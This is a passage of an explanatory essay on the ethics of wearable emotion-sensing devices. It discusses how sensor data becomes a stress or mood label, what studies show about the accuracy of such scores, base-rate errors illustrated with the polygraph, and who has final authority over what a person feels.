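# The ethics of inferring and displaying a person's emotions from body sensors

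## How a body signal becomes a named feeling

An emotion-sensing system is a device or program that takes signals from a person's body and produces a statement about what the person feels. Examples include smartwatches that mark an afternoon as stressful and headsets that score mood from brain activity. The raw measurements, such as heart rate, sweating and breathing, are biodata, and the statement is a reading. Some readings go only to the person sensed, whose body supplies the signals. Others go to an operator, such as the employer, clinic or company that runs the system. The ethical problems start when biodata is turned into a reading. Sensors measure things like sweat and pulse, not feelings, so somebody has to decide which feeling the measurements indicate.

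Affective computing, the field that builds these systems, takes its name from a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT. Until then, artificial intelligence researchers had mostly ignored emotion. In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Prégent (2026) attributes this partly to the philosophers and psychologists they followed, who kept emotion out of their account of reasoning. Picard worked with bodily signals such as heart rate and blood flow, but the first products to reach a wide public used cameras. In 2016, Amazon and Microsoft both launched services that labeled pictures of faces with emotion words.

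Body sensors reached ordinary buyers through watches, wristbands and rings. In *Current Challenges of Using Wearable Devices for Online Emotion Sensing*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared sixteen wearable products that researchers could use to study emotion and found that very few were made for that purpose. Most could measure only one or two kinds of signal, but newer systems combine several. The stress feature of Google's Pixel Watch 4 uses skin conductance, heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin temperature, and some commercial platforms add video and voice. Prégent notes that bodily signals particularly appeal to developers because people can fake a smile but have little control over their sweat glands.

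Suppose Ana's employer gives her a wristband, and in the middle of a meeting it shows "Stressed, 82". Ana is keen to speak, and would say so if asked. Similar products are already on sale. Garmin's manual page *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* describes a scale from 0 to 100 on which 76 or higher counts as high stress.

Ana might complain that the reading is false. She was eager, but her employer now has a record of her as someone who finds meetings hard. She might also complain that the reading is intrusive, because even if she had been stressed, it was up to her whether to tell her colleagues. Proof that the band was accurate would answer the first complaint but not the second, and could make the intrusion worse.

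In *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, Katirai (2023) reviewed 43 articles focused on the ethics of emotion recognition, selected from 1,455, and found three areas of concern. The first is biased and unfair outcomes, which the articles attribute to shaky premises about what emotion is and how to measure it. The second is the sensitivity of emotion data. The third is harm in employment, education, healthcare and policing, where the results can have serious consequences. Katirai also describes a dilemma. If the technology works, it may reveal what people would rather keep private, and if it does not, it leads others to mistaken beliefs about them.

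Most of that literature is about cameras pointed at faces, so its findings on bias apply only partly to wristbands. The concerns about sensitive data and workplaces apply more easily, since neither depends on the type of sensor. Several of the 43 articles come from a single research group. The review is a good summary of scholars' concerns, but it includes no estimate of how often the harms occur.

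### From sensor to screen

Six steps separate Ana's wrist from the words on the display: signal, cleaning, features, model, label and display.

A band that measures skin conductance passes a small current between electrodes and records how easily it flows. To measure the pulse, most bands shine a light into the skin and detect the change in blood volume with each beat. Jiang and colleagues class this optical method as indirect because it estimates the timing of heartbeats from blood volume in the wrist, whereas electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical activity.

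The raw signal is then cleaned, because it also picks up arm movements and slipping straps. Gargano, Machkour and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Physiological Features in Affective Computing*, describe the middle steps in unusual detail, using recordings of 30 healthy young adults who watched eight short videos meant to relax, frighten, amuse or bore them. From the heart trace they located each beat and kept only the intervals between beats. They reduced the skin signal from 1,000 samples a second to 50 and split it into a slowly drifting level and the quick peaks on top of it. Then they cut every recording down to its last 116 seconds, the length of the shortest.

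The length of the window matters because a short one contains few heartbeats. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar procedure with ten-second windows. A resting heart beats about a dozen times in ten seconds, which is little data for measuring how the gaps between beats vary.

Features are numbers that summarise a window of sensor data, such as the average gap between heartbeats, the number of skin-conductance peaks, or the height of the tallest peak. Gargano and colleagues computed 164 features, most of them from heart data.

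The model turns features into an output. In the oldest kind of model, an engineer writes the rules by hand. Prégent gives the example of a rule that outputs "surprise" when the heart rate passes 120, the eyes are wide and the mouth is open. In machine learning, a program instead extracts statistical patterns from labelled examples. In deep learning, the program also picks out the features, which usually gives better results but makes it hard to trace how the model produced a given output.

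The name for a feeling comes from the labels in the training data, which are set long before anyone puts on the band. Each training example needs a correct answer, but developers can't look up a volunteer's true emotion. Instead they use the volunteer's own report, an outside annotator's judgement, or the situation the volunteer was in. Google's *How we trained Fitbit's Body Response feature to detect stress* explains that the company had to make people stressed to build the feature, so it gave them a surprise maths test. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes a similar process in emotion science. Researchers fix the categories first, choose films or scenarios that should bring out typical cases, and then train a program to tell the results apart. A model trained only to sort volunteers into "resting" and "stressed" can give only those two answers.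 If the makers of Ana's band trained it that way, it could not have shown "keen".

The last step is the display, and companies are often more careful in their help pages than on the screen. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, tells customers that the ring detects "physiological activation" and cannot detect psychological stress. Google's *How Fitbit can help you measure stress* refers to moments of "physical stress or excitement". Garmin's *Stress Tracking* lists a new job, a first date and the morning of a big race among the possible causes of a raised score, along with stimulants and illness. A wearer who has read these pages knows that a high score might come from a good day, but a manager looking at a dashboard probably has not read them.

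### Arousal and valence

Psychologists often place feelings on two scales. Arousal is how activated a feeling is, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Stress and keenness are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, so Ana's complaint of falsehood depends on whether a wristband can detect valence.

| Signal | What the sensor picks up | What else moves it, or limits its use |
|---|---|---|
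| Skin conductance | How easily a small current crosses the skin, which rises with sweating | Heat and exertion |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Exertion, stimulants, illness |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between beats | Sleep, exercise, and the breathing cycle |
| Breathing | Rate and depth of breaths | Speech, exertion, and the person's own choice |
| Brain activity | Electrical activity at the scalp | Eye and muscle movement; electrodes must sit at exact places on the head |

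The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body without our attention, has a sympathetic branch that prepares the body for action and a parasympathetic branch that dominates at rest. Only the sympathetic branch drives the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a fairly clean measure of activation, which occurs in both terror and delight. Both branches act on the heart at once, so its behaviour is harder to interpret. Heart-rate variability mostly reflects the parasympathetic branch. A drop means the body has left its resting state, but the cause can't be determined from the measurement.

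Gargano and colleagues tested 164 features and found only two that reliably tracked reported arousal. Both came from the skin, and none came from the heart. Together they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in arousal. The group confirmed the two features on the same 240 recordings it had used to find them, so the finding still needs to be tested on a new sample. *Brain and Body Emotional Responses* reports that a classifier using every heart-rate-variability measure did no better than chance at separating positive from negative emotion, but that accuracy reached around 60 per cent once the researchers had selected the most useful measures.

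Heart rate may well carry some information about valence, but a designer could not turn it into a rule that holds from one situation to the next. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists it among the measures that past research ties to valence, along with facial muscle activity, which a wristband cannot measure. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, showed 51 people emotional pictures for six seconds each and found that the heart slowed more when people felt worse. But Wu, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate*, used film clips and found the lowest heart rates during amusement, with no significant difference between anger, fear and a neutral state.

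Pleasant emotions are also hard to identify from body signals. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cites a meta-analysis by Behnke and colleagues in which positive emotions produced weak and highly variable bodily changes, or none, and could not be told apart from one another. This makes it less likely that a better algorithm will soon recognise Ana's eagerness.

It also complicates Katirai's dilemma, which treats revealing and misjudging as alternatives. The band was probably right that Ana's body was activated, which she might have preferred to keep from her employer, but it was wrong about what the activation meant. She can therefore object that the same reading both exposed and misjudged her.

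### Three theories of what there is to read

Whether better sensors could ever close the gap depends on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that.

Basic emotion theory holds that a handful of emotions, such as anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness, are inborn programs, each with its own expression and bodily pattern. Paul Ekman, the psychologist most associated with the view, built it largely on studies of faces. If he is right, reading a feeling from the body is an engineering problem, and a person would find it hard to hide these emotions from a good enough device. Ana's wrong reading would then come from poor sensors or a poor model.

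Appraisal theory starts from how a person evaluates an event, including whether it helps or threatens what they want and whether they can cope with it. Bodily change is only one of several components of an emotion. *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* uses a questionnaire in this tradition that describes emotions by 68 features, of which 11 concern bodily reactions and 21 concern how the person evaluates the event. Ana's pulse may race because she sees the meeting as an opportunity or because she sees it as a threat, and a wristband doesn't measure how she sees it. Some appraisal theorists, however, hold that each kind of evaluation causes its own bodily pattern, in which case sensors might be able to tell emotions apart.

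According to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, emotions have no bodily signatures at all. The brain makes an emotion on the spot by interpreting sensations from the body, using the situation and concepts the person has learned. "Anger" therefore covers a varied set of episodes. Someone who shouts in anger needs different things from their heart and lungs than someone who freezes in anger, so their bodies should respond differently. On this view, Ana's understanding of her racing pulse as keenness is part of what made it keenness. Even a device with very fine sensors, then, could not read the feeling without taking account of her understanding and her situation.

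The largest test so far favours Barrett's side. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that had induced emotions in healthy adults and measured the autonomic response. About 59 per cent of the measures rose on average across emotions, but the pattern of rises did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal between instances of the same emotion, and the method of inducing the emotion mostly did not explain this variation. In *Variation is the norm*, a note to her book on the theory, Barrett adds that this does not mean that emotions are illusions or that the body's responses are random.

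Barrett co-wrote the meta-analysis, and defenders of the older view have a reply to it. They say laboratory films and pictures may be too weak to set off a full emotion, and that clear signatures would appear in real life. They could be right, but that would be little help to a company that trains its detector on laboratory stress, because its training data would include the same weak cases. The pooled studies also cannot rule out that one person's body behaves fairly consistently in familiar situations. Some of the studies' evidence would not apply to a system that learned Ana's habits over months and knew she was in a meeting, but that system would have to collect far more data about her.

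### Choosing a theory without meaning to

Few wristband makers publicly commit to a model of emotion, but Stark and Hoey (2021) argue in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the makers rely on one anyway. Their taxonomy sorts emotion technologies by the model of emotion behind the system, which designers may have adopted "either explicitly or implicitly", and by the proxy data, the observable thing that stands in for the feeling. Proxy data can be physiological, auditory, haptic, behavioural, semantic (words and emoji) or social.

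Their models only roughly match the three theories above. Motivational models, of which basic emotion theory is the best known, treat emotions as inner drives that cause behaviour. Evaluative models correspond to appraisal theory. Experiential models define an emotion by how it feels to the person who has it. Stark and Hoey merge the evaluative and experiential models in their table because theorists increasingly combine them, and they count Barrett's view as a hybrid.

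The table lists more technologies under the motivational model than under the evaluative and experiential ones. The motivational model covers face analysis, voice diagnostics, skin-conductance sensing, the tracking of phone behaviour and the scoring of text for sentiment. The other two cover a few research projects, including an effort to translate brain patterns of emotional experience into data. Stark and Hoey attribute the popularity of basic emotion theory to how easily it turns into software, because a short list of emotions, each with outward signs, provides most of what a classifier needs. Kirsten Boehner, Phoebe Sengers and other critics of Picard objected to this way of thinking almost from the start. They argued that treating emotion as information to extract ignores how people make emotions together, in a culture and in conversation.

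A stress score may not come from basic emotion theory, since stress is not on Ekman's list and the engineers may have had only the physiology of strain in mind. But a designer who displays "Stressed" based on pulse and sweat still has to assume that a bodily pattern is enough to identify the feeling, which non-causal appraisal theorists and constructionists deny. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) makes a related distinction for written text between inferring what a speaker feels, what the speaker is trying to convey, and what a listener takes the speaker to feel. Mohammad thinks researchers most often misuse the first of these.

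A designer can also avoid this assumption. A band could display "your body is more activated than usual", which is roughly what the sensor data support under any of the three theories. Ana could then say whether she was worried or eager. Oura's help page uses similar wording. But employers and customers tend to want a named feeling, so a reading like "activated, 82" would be harder to sell.

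## How often readings are wrong

Ana's band mislabeled her feeling, but a reading can also fail at an earlier step or be less accurate for some people than for others. This section distinguishes four kinds of error because each has a different remedy.

The simplest source of error is a bad signal. If the strap slips or the arm moves, the numbers no longer describe the pulse. In *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation* (Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues, 2025), 24 office workers in Japan wore a research wristband through their working days. A second watch prompted them to report their mood only after the wrist had been still for 50 seconds, but the researchers still threw out almost half the data as too noisy. According to *Putting the usability of wearable technology in forensic psychiatry to the test*, researchers have validated that wristband's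 heart-rate variability figures only at rest or with very little movement. Better hardware and stricter filtering reduce this error, but stricter filtering also leaves more gaps in the record.

An accurate signal can have a cause other than emotion. Ana's pulse may be up because she has just climbed the stairs, the room is hot, or she has had coffee. Makers try to allow for this. Garmin's algorithm gives no stress score while the watch detects physical activity, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*. Posture and time of day may still affect the remaining scores, and a meal can raise them. Motion sensors and some knowledge of the wearer's day would help distinguish these causes from emotion.

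Sometimes the signal is good and the cause is emotional, but the system identifies the wrong feeling, as happened to Ana. Van der Mee, who has studied Garmin's stress score, gave VU Amsterdam the example of a husband playing a video game. His heart rate rises because he is excited, and the watch cannot distinguish this from stress, however accurately it measures his heart rate.

Finally, a model can fit other people better than it fits the wearer. If Ana's heart responds less sharply than those of the volunteers who supplied the training data, or her resting values are unusual, it will misread her repeatedly. In *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students and found that half used the same public recordings of 15 people, twelve men and three women.

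### What counts as the right answer

An error rate depends on what the researchers treat as correct. In 97 of the 134 studies, the label came from a task such as public speaking or mental arithmetic, with a rest period for comparison. Only 11 trained their models on survey answers from the participants. A task label records what a volunteer was doing, which may not match how they felt, since some people don't find arithmetic stressful. The researchers who made the 15-person recordings reported 93 per cent accuracy in detecting stress, but that figure comes from a staged test with sensors worn on the chest.

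Reported accuracy depends on the scoring rule as much as on the label. Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) compare two influential early experiments, each on a single person, in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*. In 81 per cent of cases, Picard's group correctly identified which of eight emotions the person was trying to feel. Another group reported 90 per cent accuracy for valence and 97 per cent for arousal. But it was predicting how other people had rated the photographs shown, and it counted any prediction within the range of those ratings as correct, so its higher figures may reflect an easier test.

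Self-report comes closer to measuring what "stressed" means, but it is fallible too. People answer one short question about a state with many parts, and they may misremember. The way they use the scale can also change over time. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who gives finding five dollars in the street the top rating for pleasantness, then later gives winning the lottery the same rating. Even a perfect sensor would only partly agree with noisy answers, so a weak match alone does not prove that the device is at fault.

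A company that dismisses self-report also gives up its grounds for calling a reading of feelings accurate, because it has no better access to the feeling than the person's own account. Whether to believe the device or the person when they disagree is a separate question. A useful way to measure error is to check whether the same sensors agree with something else they ought to detect, as some of the studies below do.

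### Twelve teams and thirty people

Coles and colleagues ran a contest in which every team used the same recordings and followed the same rules. The set-up resembled the one that Gargano and colleagues analysed, with 30 adults in Germany watching eight videos, two for each of four emotions. As they watched, they used a joystick to rate how pleasant and how activated they felt, each on a nine-point scale. Sensors recorded heart activity, pulse, skin conductance, breathing, skin temperature and the activity of three muscles, two of them in the face, which is much more than a wristband picks up.

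Twelve teams completed the contest, in which they predicted the joystick ratings from the body signals. The organisers split the data in four ways to test how well each model worked on cases outside its training data.

| Split | Trained on | Tested on | Teams that beat the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By person | Four-fifths of the people | The remaining people | 7 of 12 |
| By time | The start of each video | Later parts of the same videos | 7 of 12 |
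| By emotion | Three of the emotions | The fourth emotion | 5 of 12 |
| By video | One video for each emotion | The other video for that emotion | 3 of 12 |

The organisers compared each team with two simple baselines. One guessed at random within the scale, and the other always gave the average rating from the training data. Every team beat random guessing on every split. But the teams beat the average-rating baseline in only 22 of 48 comparisons (46 per cent), even though they had a full set of laboratory sensors and the baseline used none. They did worst on an unfamiliar video, which is discouraging for a consumer product because daily life consists largely of situations that were not in the training data.

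The organisers then chose the three models they judged most promising and replaced the body signals with random numbers to test whether the models were using data from the heart and skin. Predictions got worse in all but one of the twelve tests. So the models had learned something from the body, but not much, since real signals improved the predictions by at most 0.33 points on the nine-point scale. Most of the models' advantage over random guessing probably came from learning which ratings people tend to give.

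The contest does not settle which theory of emotion is right. One team's predictions were more accurate for new people than for later moments, which might suggest that emotions affect different people's bodies in similar ways, but other teams found the opposite. The contest also involved only 30 people sitting still, and many teams wanted more time and data. A company with years of recordings might do better, but its customers would be moving about and wearing fewer sensors.

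### Garmin's score and what wearers said

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji et al., 2025) is the largest comparison between a smartwatch's readings and its wearers' own reports. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 fitness band for 85 days. Up to four times a day, they received a phone prompt to rate "I feel stressed right now" from one to seven. The researchers compared each answer with the band's average stress score for the surrounding half hour. The study's analyses covered up to 781 students, 730 of whom had enough data for the stress analysis.

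The band's score rose by about half a point out of 100 for each one-point rise in a student's stress rating, so a student who went from "not at all" to "very much" stressed would show an average rise of about three points. The time of day made far more difference, with scores 19 to 23 points higher at midday, in the afternoon and in the evening than in the morning. For a substantial number of students, the score fell as they felt more stressed. The link stayed weak when the team repeated the analysis with windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each survey.

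The same band did better on sleep. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the link between how well students said they had slept and how long the band recorded them sleeping was 0.26, compared with 0.026 for the link between felt and measured stress. The students answered both questions in the same one-line format, so careless answering cannot fully explain the weak link for stress. The vagueness of the word "stress" might explain more of it.

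Siepe and colleagues excluded students with moderate to high levels of depression and several other mental health problems, and the average stress rating was only 2.4 out of 7, which left less variation to detect. Garmin does not publish enough detail about its algorithm for anyone to reproduce it. More than half of Garmin's scores fell between 0 and 25, with many at exactly 25, the top of the "no stress" range. The researchers speculate that Garmin wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed.

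*Garmin Vivosmart can't measure stress* (2025), by the sports-watch reviewer The5krunner, calls the study a waste of public money. It objects that the band dates from 2018, that nobody outside Garmin had checked its heart-rate variability readings, and that the question put to students was too vague.

Four months later, an experiment answered part of that objection. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, fitted 60 people with the same band and a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity, then gave them restful and mentally stressful tasks. Garmin's score differed between the two conditions and correlated with measures from the strap, so it did track heart activity. Yet it barely predicted how stressed people said they were. Heart rate alone predicted that better, even though the score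 is partly calculated from heart rate. People's answers therefore did correspond to something measurable in the body, and Garmin's processing appears to have lost some of that information.

The score may instead rise with positive moods. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Van der Mee and colleagues collected mood reports five times a day for 28 days from 95 healthy Dutch university students, 80 of them women. Scores were higher when students reported positive moods of moderate or high intensity and lower when they felt calm or relaxed. The scores had no association with negative moods, including highly activated ones. The researchers explain that the score mainly reflects the parasympathetic branch, so it shows only that a person is not relaxed. For someone like Ana, a high score would be better evidence of enthusiasm than of distress.

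All three studies concern one company's score, and a product that also measures skin conductance could be more or less accurate. The two daily-life studies followed students in the Netherlands. Still, the score was a poor guide to whether someone felt stressed, both in the laboratory and in daily life.

### New wearers and unequal error

Kunc and colleagues tested whether much more data would help. They trained a model on more than two million ten-second pulse recordings, collected in everyday life by the optical sensors in 22 people's smartwatches. They then tested it on 24 other people, who had answered "yes" or "no" 3,066 times in total when their phones asked whether they had just felt an intense emotion. The model did not have to name the emotion, so its task was easier than the task of Ana's band.

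The team measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect performance. For people whose data the model had not been trained on, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.48, while random guessing scored 0.46. The sensors do not explain the poor results, since the same method distinguished moving from keeping still with a score of about 0.87. When the team trained a separate model on data from each person's earlier days, the score rose to 0.54, against 0.49 for guessing. That gain is statistically reliable but small.

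The test may have lowered the results by using windows of only ten seconds and by asking about many moments that an earlier emotion detector had chosen. Some of the "no" moments therefore probably produced body signals resembling those of emotion, which would make them harder to sort than moments picked at random.

Personal data also goes out of date. Sakimura and colleagues fitted models to data from six office workers in their study who had reported enough moments of both high and low arousal. The models were right 77 per cent of the time within the first three-month period and 72 per cent of the time on data from a second period some months later. These percentages make the models look better than they were, because one answer was more common than the other. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.59 in the first period and 0.55 in the second. The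 researchers suggest updating such models about every five months. Each update requires wearers to report how they feel again, so a device sold as a way to avoid asking people would still have to ask them regularly.

Errors are also likely to be more common for some groups than others. Kunc and colleagues warn that optical sensors can perform worse on darker skin, which absorbs more of the light they rely on. They excluded anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more because the signal deteriorated. They also excluded people with heart disease or mental health disorders, whose conditions and medication can change the body's normal state, and they advise such people not to use systems trained on healthy volunteers. They did not measure how much accuracy differs for any of these groups. But when researchers exclude the people a device is likely to misread, the published error rates will be too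 low for buyers like those left out. As one remedy, Kunc and colleagues recommend adding skin conductance, which does not depend on light.

### How many alerts are true

Suppose Ana's band were far more accurate than anything in these everyday studies. It detects 85 per cent of stressed moments (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alert in 85 per cent of the others (its specificity). Over some weeks it makes 1,000 checks, and Ana is actually stressed at 100 of them.

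Suppose a band that is 85 per cent accurate for both stressed and unstressed moments makes 1,000 checks, and the wearer is stressed at 100 of them. The band detects 85 of the stressed moments and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900. Only 85 of its 220 alerts, or 39 per cent, are right. Most alerts are therefore wrong, though a manager might assume that 85 per cent of them are right. A band that never gave an alert would be useless, but it would be right at 900 of the 1,000 checks, for a higher overall accuracy of 90 per cent.

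The share of alerts that are right depends on how common stress is. If Ana had been stressed at 500 of the checks, the same band would have produced 425 true alerts and 75 false ones, so 85 per cent of its alerts would have been right. Laboratory studies often contain plenty of stress because the researchers induce it, but an ordinary working week may contain less.

The US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, made the same kind of calculation for lie detectors. A polygraph records signals such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the council imagined screening 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than it thought any real polygraph would be.

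| Case | People or moments checked | True cases | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's band, stress at half the checks | 1,000 | 500 | 425 | 75 | 85% |
| Ana's band, stress at a tenth of the checks | 1,000 | 100 | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 39 | 5% |

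When a polygraph is used to screen a group of employees that includes ten spies, a stricter threshold for failing lets almost all the loyal employees pass, but it also lets eight of the spies pass. The National Research Council showed that how rare the target is matters more than how accurate the test is or where the examiner sets the threshold. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold.

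Stress is much more common than spying, so a wristband's alerts will be right far more often than the council's polygraph results. But the council found that fear of being judged a liar can produce the same bodily responses as lying, just as keenness can produce the same responses as stress. It also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may respond as liars are expected to, which is another way errors can fall unevenly.

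The council concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only prompt further investigation and never decide what happens to an employee. It noted that doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they often have a better test to follow up with, but no such test existed for the polygraph. A stress alert has an easy follow-up, which is to ask the person, and how much the errors harm workers and patients depends on whether anyone asks.

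The calculation for Ana also treats false alerts as independent of one another. If the model fits her badly, or if she is keen in every meeting, false alerts will cluster on her and on the same occasions. A month of readings would then look like a consistent pattern when it was the same mistake repeated.

### Strain or feeling

Defenders of these products say that critics have misunderstood the word "stress", which in physiology can mean any strain on the body, including exercise, illness and digestion, whether or not the person feels anything. In this sense, Ana's reading of 82 may have been correct. The5krunner quotes the fitness website Pulse, which argues that a device is working perfectly when it recognises a workout as highly stressful. Garmin (2025) makes a narrower case, citing a Northeastern University researcher who found that one of its watches measured heart-rate variability well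 enough to substitute for research-grade equipment.

Evidence supports the reply that the score measures bodily strain rather than felt stress. Siepe and colleagues call the mismatch a possible "semantic gap" between the bodily and psychological meanings of stress. They cite a study in which the Vivosmart 4's stress scores rose after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. They say their own results do not show that the score is wrong or useless, and that it might help predict things people would not report. The chest strap experiment also shows that outsiders can check claims about the heart, so a score described as a measure of strain can still be tested.

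The workout is a poor example, because Garmin's score is blank during detected exercise. According to the study of nurses, this avoids mistaking exertion for psychological stress. Movement also distorts the signal, which is another reason to leave exercise out. Still, it is odd for a measure of strain to omit the most obvious form of bodily strain, and the study's description suggests that users want the score to indicate something closer to a feeling.

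A company cannot choose how its customers will understand a label. Garmin acknowledges that interpreting stress is not straightforward, according to Khaleej Times' *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds*, but most people use the word "stress" for an unpleasant state connected to their lives. Van der Mee and colleagues call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading for this reason.

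A maker that relies on the strain defence therefore must not let the screen imply that the wearer feels stressed, that the state is unpleasant, or that whatever the wearer was doing at the time caused it. Showing "Stressed, 82" in the middle of a meeting implies all three, while "your body is more activated than usual" implies none of them. A low score must not appear as "calm" or "content", since a person can be miserable while sitting still. A dashboard should not present Ana's 82 and a colleague's 60 as directly comparable, because time of day, posture, medication and skin tone can all affect the result.

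## Who has the last word on what a person feels

Ana's wristband shows "Stressed, 82", but Ana says she is keen to speak, so a manager who knows both has to decide which to believe. In ordinary life, people settle such questions by asking. If a friend's hands are shaking before a talk and she says she is only cold, we usually believe her, though she has offered no evidence. Philosophers say she has first-person authority, which Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes roughly as being owed deference, and usually getting it, when you say what state of mind you are in.

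A person can have first-person authority about their mental states without being infallible about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), a person is infallible about a mental state only if they cannot be mistaken about being in it, and few if any philosophers today think people are infallible about all their mental states. In the entry's example, Kate trusts her mother but comes to believe that she distrusts her, because her therapist says so.

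It is harder to say whether someone else could know a person's feelings better than that person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection develops the philosopher Crispin Wright's comparison with a kaleidoscope. If you are holding one, anyone who wants to know which colour dominates will ask you. But you might be colour-blind without knowing it, and an engineer might build a detector that works out the pattern from outside. Wright thought our access to our own minds must differ from this, at least in some respects. Philosophers who see introspection as a kind of detection think the comparison is more accurate. If they are right, readings from a good enough wristband could be grounds for overruling Ana about what she feels.

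Kim, a researcher on emotion AI, proposed a norm called affective sovereignty, which gives the person being sensed the final say on what their emotion means. In *Who gets to say how you feel?*, Kim explains that the idea came from unease at treating a statistical model as a better authority on someone's feelings than the person themselves. Kim has also built software to enforce the norm, but the norm can be assessed separately.

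Defenders of the norm that Ana has the "final say" on her feelings mean that nobody may treat a different account as settled without her agreement. They don't mean that whatever she says about her feelings is true, which would bring back the claim that she is infallible about them. Under this norm, the manager may suspect that Ana is nervous, but the company may not record "stressed" as a fact over her objection.

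### Why the person sensed

One argument for giving Ana the final say is that she has the best access to what matters:

1. Which emotion someone has depends partly on context, including what they want, what they remember and what they take the event to mean.
2. The person sensed knows far more of this context than anyone else does.
3. The party who knows most of what bears on a question should decide it by default.

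The conclusion is that Ana should decide by default. Appraisal theorists and constructionists accept the first premise, but a strict basic emotion theorist might say that the bodily pattern is enough. The second premise is usually true, but a spouse or close friend sometimes shares much of the context. An operator that combined Ana's pulse with her calendar, messages and years of past answers would also know more about her situation than it could learn from the wristband alone. If access were the only ground for her authority, the operator could weaken that authority by watching her more closely, which seems the wrong result.

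In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran gives another argument, which doesn't depend on who has more information. He treats a person as an agent who makes up their own mind, while most theories of self-knowledge treat the person as a spectator. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky rather than examine yourself. Moran calls this transparency, because you answer a question about your mind by answering one about the world. You are entitled to do this only if your reasons settle what you believe. When they do, saying "I believe it will rain" is what Moran calls an avowal, which tells others your belief and takes responsibility for it. Nobody else can take that responsibility for you, however well they predict your beliefs.

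On this argument, when a colleague asks Ana whether she is worried about the meeting, she thinks about the meeting. She has prepared, she has something to say, and she sees little to lose. By answering "No, I'm keen", she commits to seeing the meeting that way, and her colleagues can expect her to speak up. A wristband could predict her answer, but only she can take responsibility for it, so better sensors do not weaken this ground for her authority.

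How far the argument covers emotions is less clear. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, separates deliberative questions, which a person answers by coming to a decision, from theoretical questions, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", which they answer by discovering something already there. Moran thinks that describing your own emotion can sometimes change it, but only where discovery and decision work together. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, adds that authority extends only as far as a person's reasons determine their attitudes, and calls this capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect". Phobias are an exception, because someone who knows that a spider is harmless can't find out whether they fear it by considering whether it is dangerous.

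The philosopher Victoria McGeer offers a broader version of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge describes. She holds that when you say you want to go to the beach, you commit yourself to acting accordingly, such as by going when you get the chance, whether or not you reasoned your way to the desire. Her account suits keenness fairly well, since a keen person is expected to take part. It suits a vague low mood much less well, because the person may not have committed to doing anything in particular.

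Whoever has the final say will sometimes be wrong, so it also matters whose mistakes do more damage. If Ana is wrong about herself, she can notice and change her mind. If a system is wrong about her and its output counts as final, the mistake can end up in a file and affect how her manager treats her. It can also change how she sees herself, as happened to Kate. By default, the final say should go to whoever's mistakes do less damage, and in an ordinary office that is Ana.

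This argument allows exceptions, because the person's own mistake is sometimes more dangerous. A patient in a mental health crisis may deny being in distress, and a nurse who accepts the denial may leave the patient alone when they most need help. But a nurse who doubts the denial can stay, ask again or call a colleague without declaring what the patient feels.

### Inoshita's argument from measurement

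Both the access argument and the argument from costs could weaken if devices became much better. Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that no improvement could give a system the final say.

Inoshita describes a stimulus, such as a written message, by its "meaning distribution", the share of a population of annotators who would give it each label under fixed instructions. This approach does not assume that each emotional moment has a single true label. The Gini–Simpson index measures the distribution's ambiguity as the chance that two randomly chosen annotators would disagree. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, so it is zero when everyone agrees. If 60 per cent would choose "sad" and 40 per cent "tired", the index is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48.

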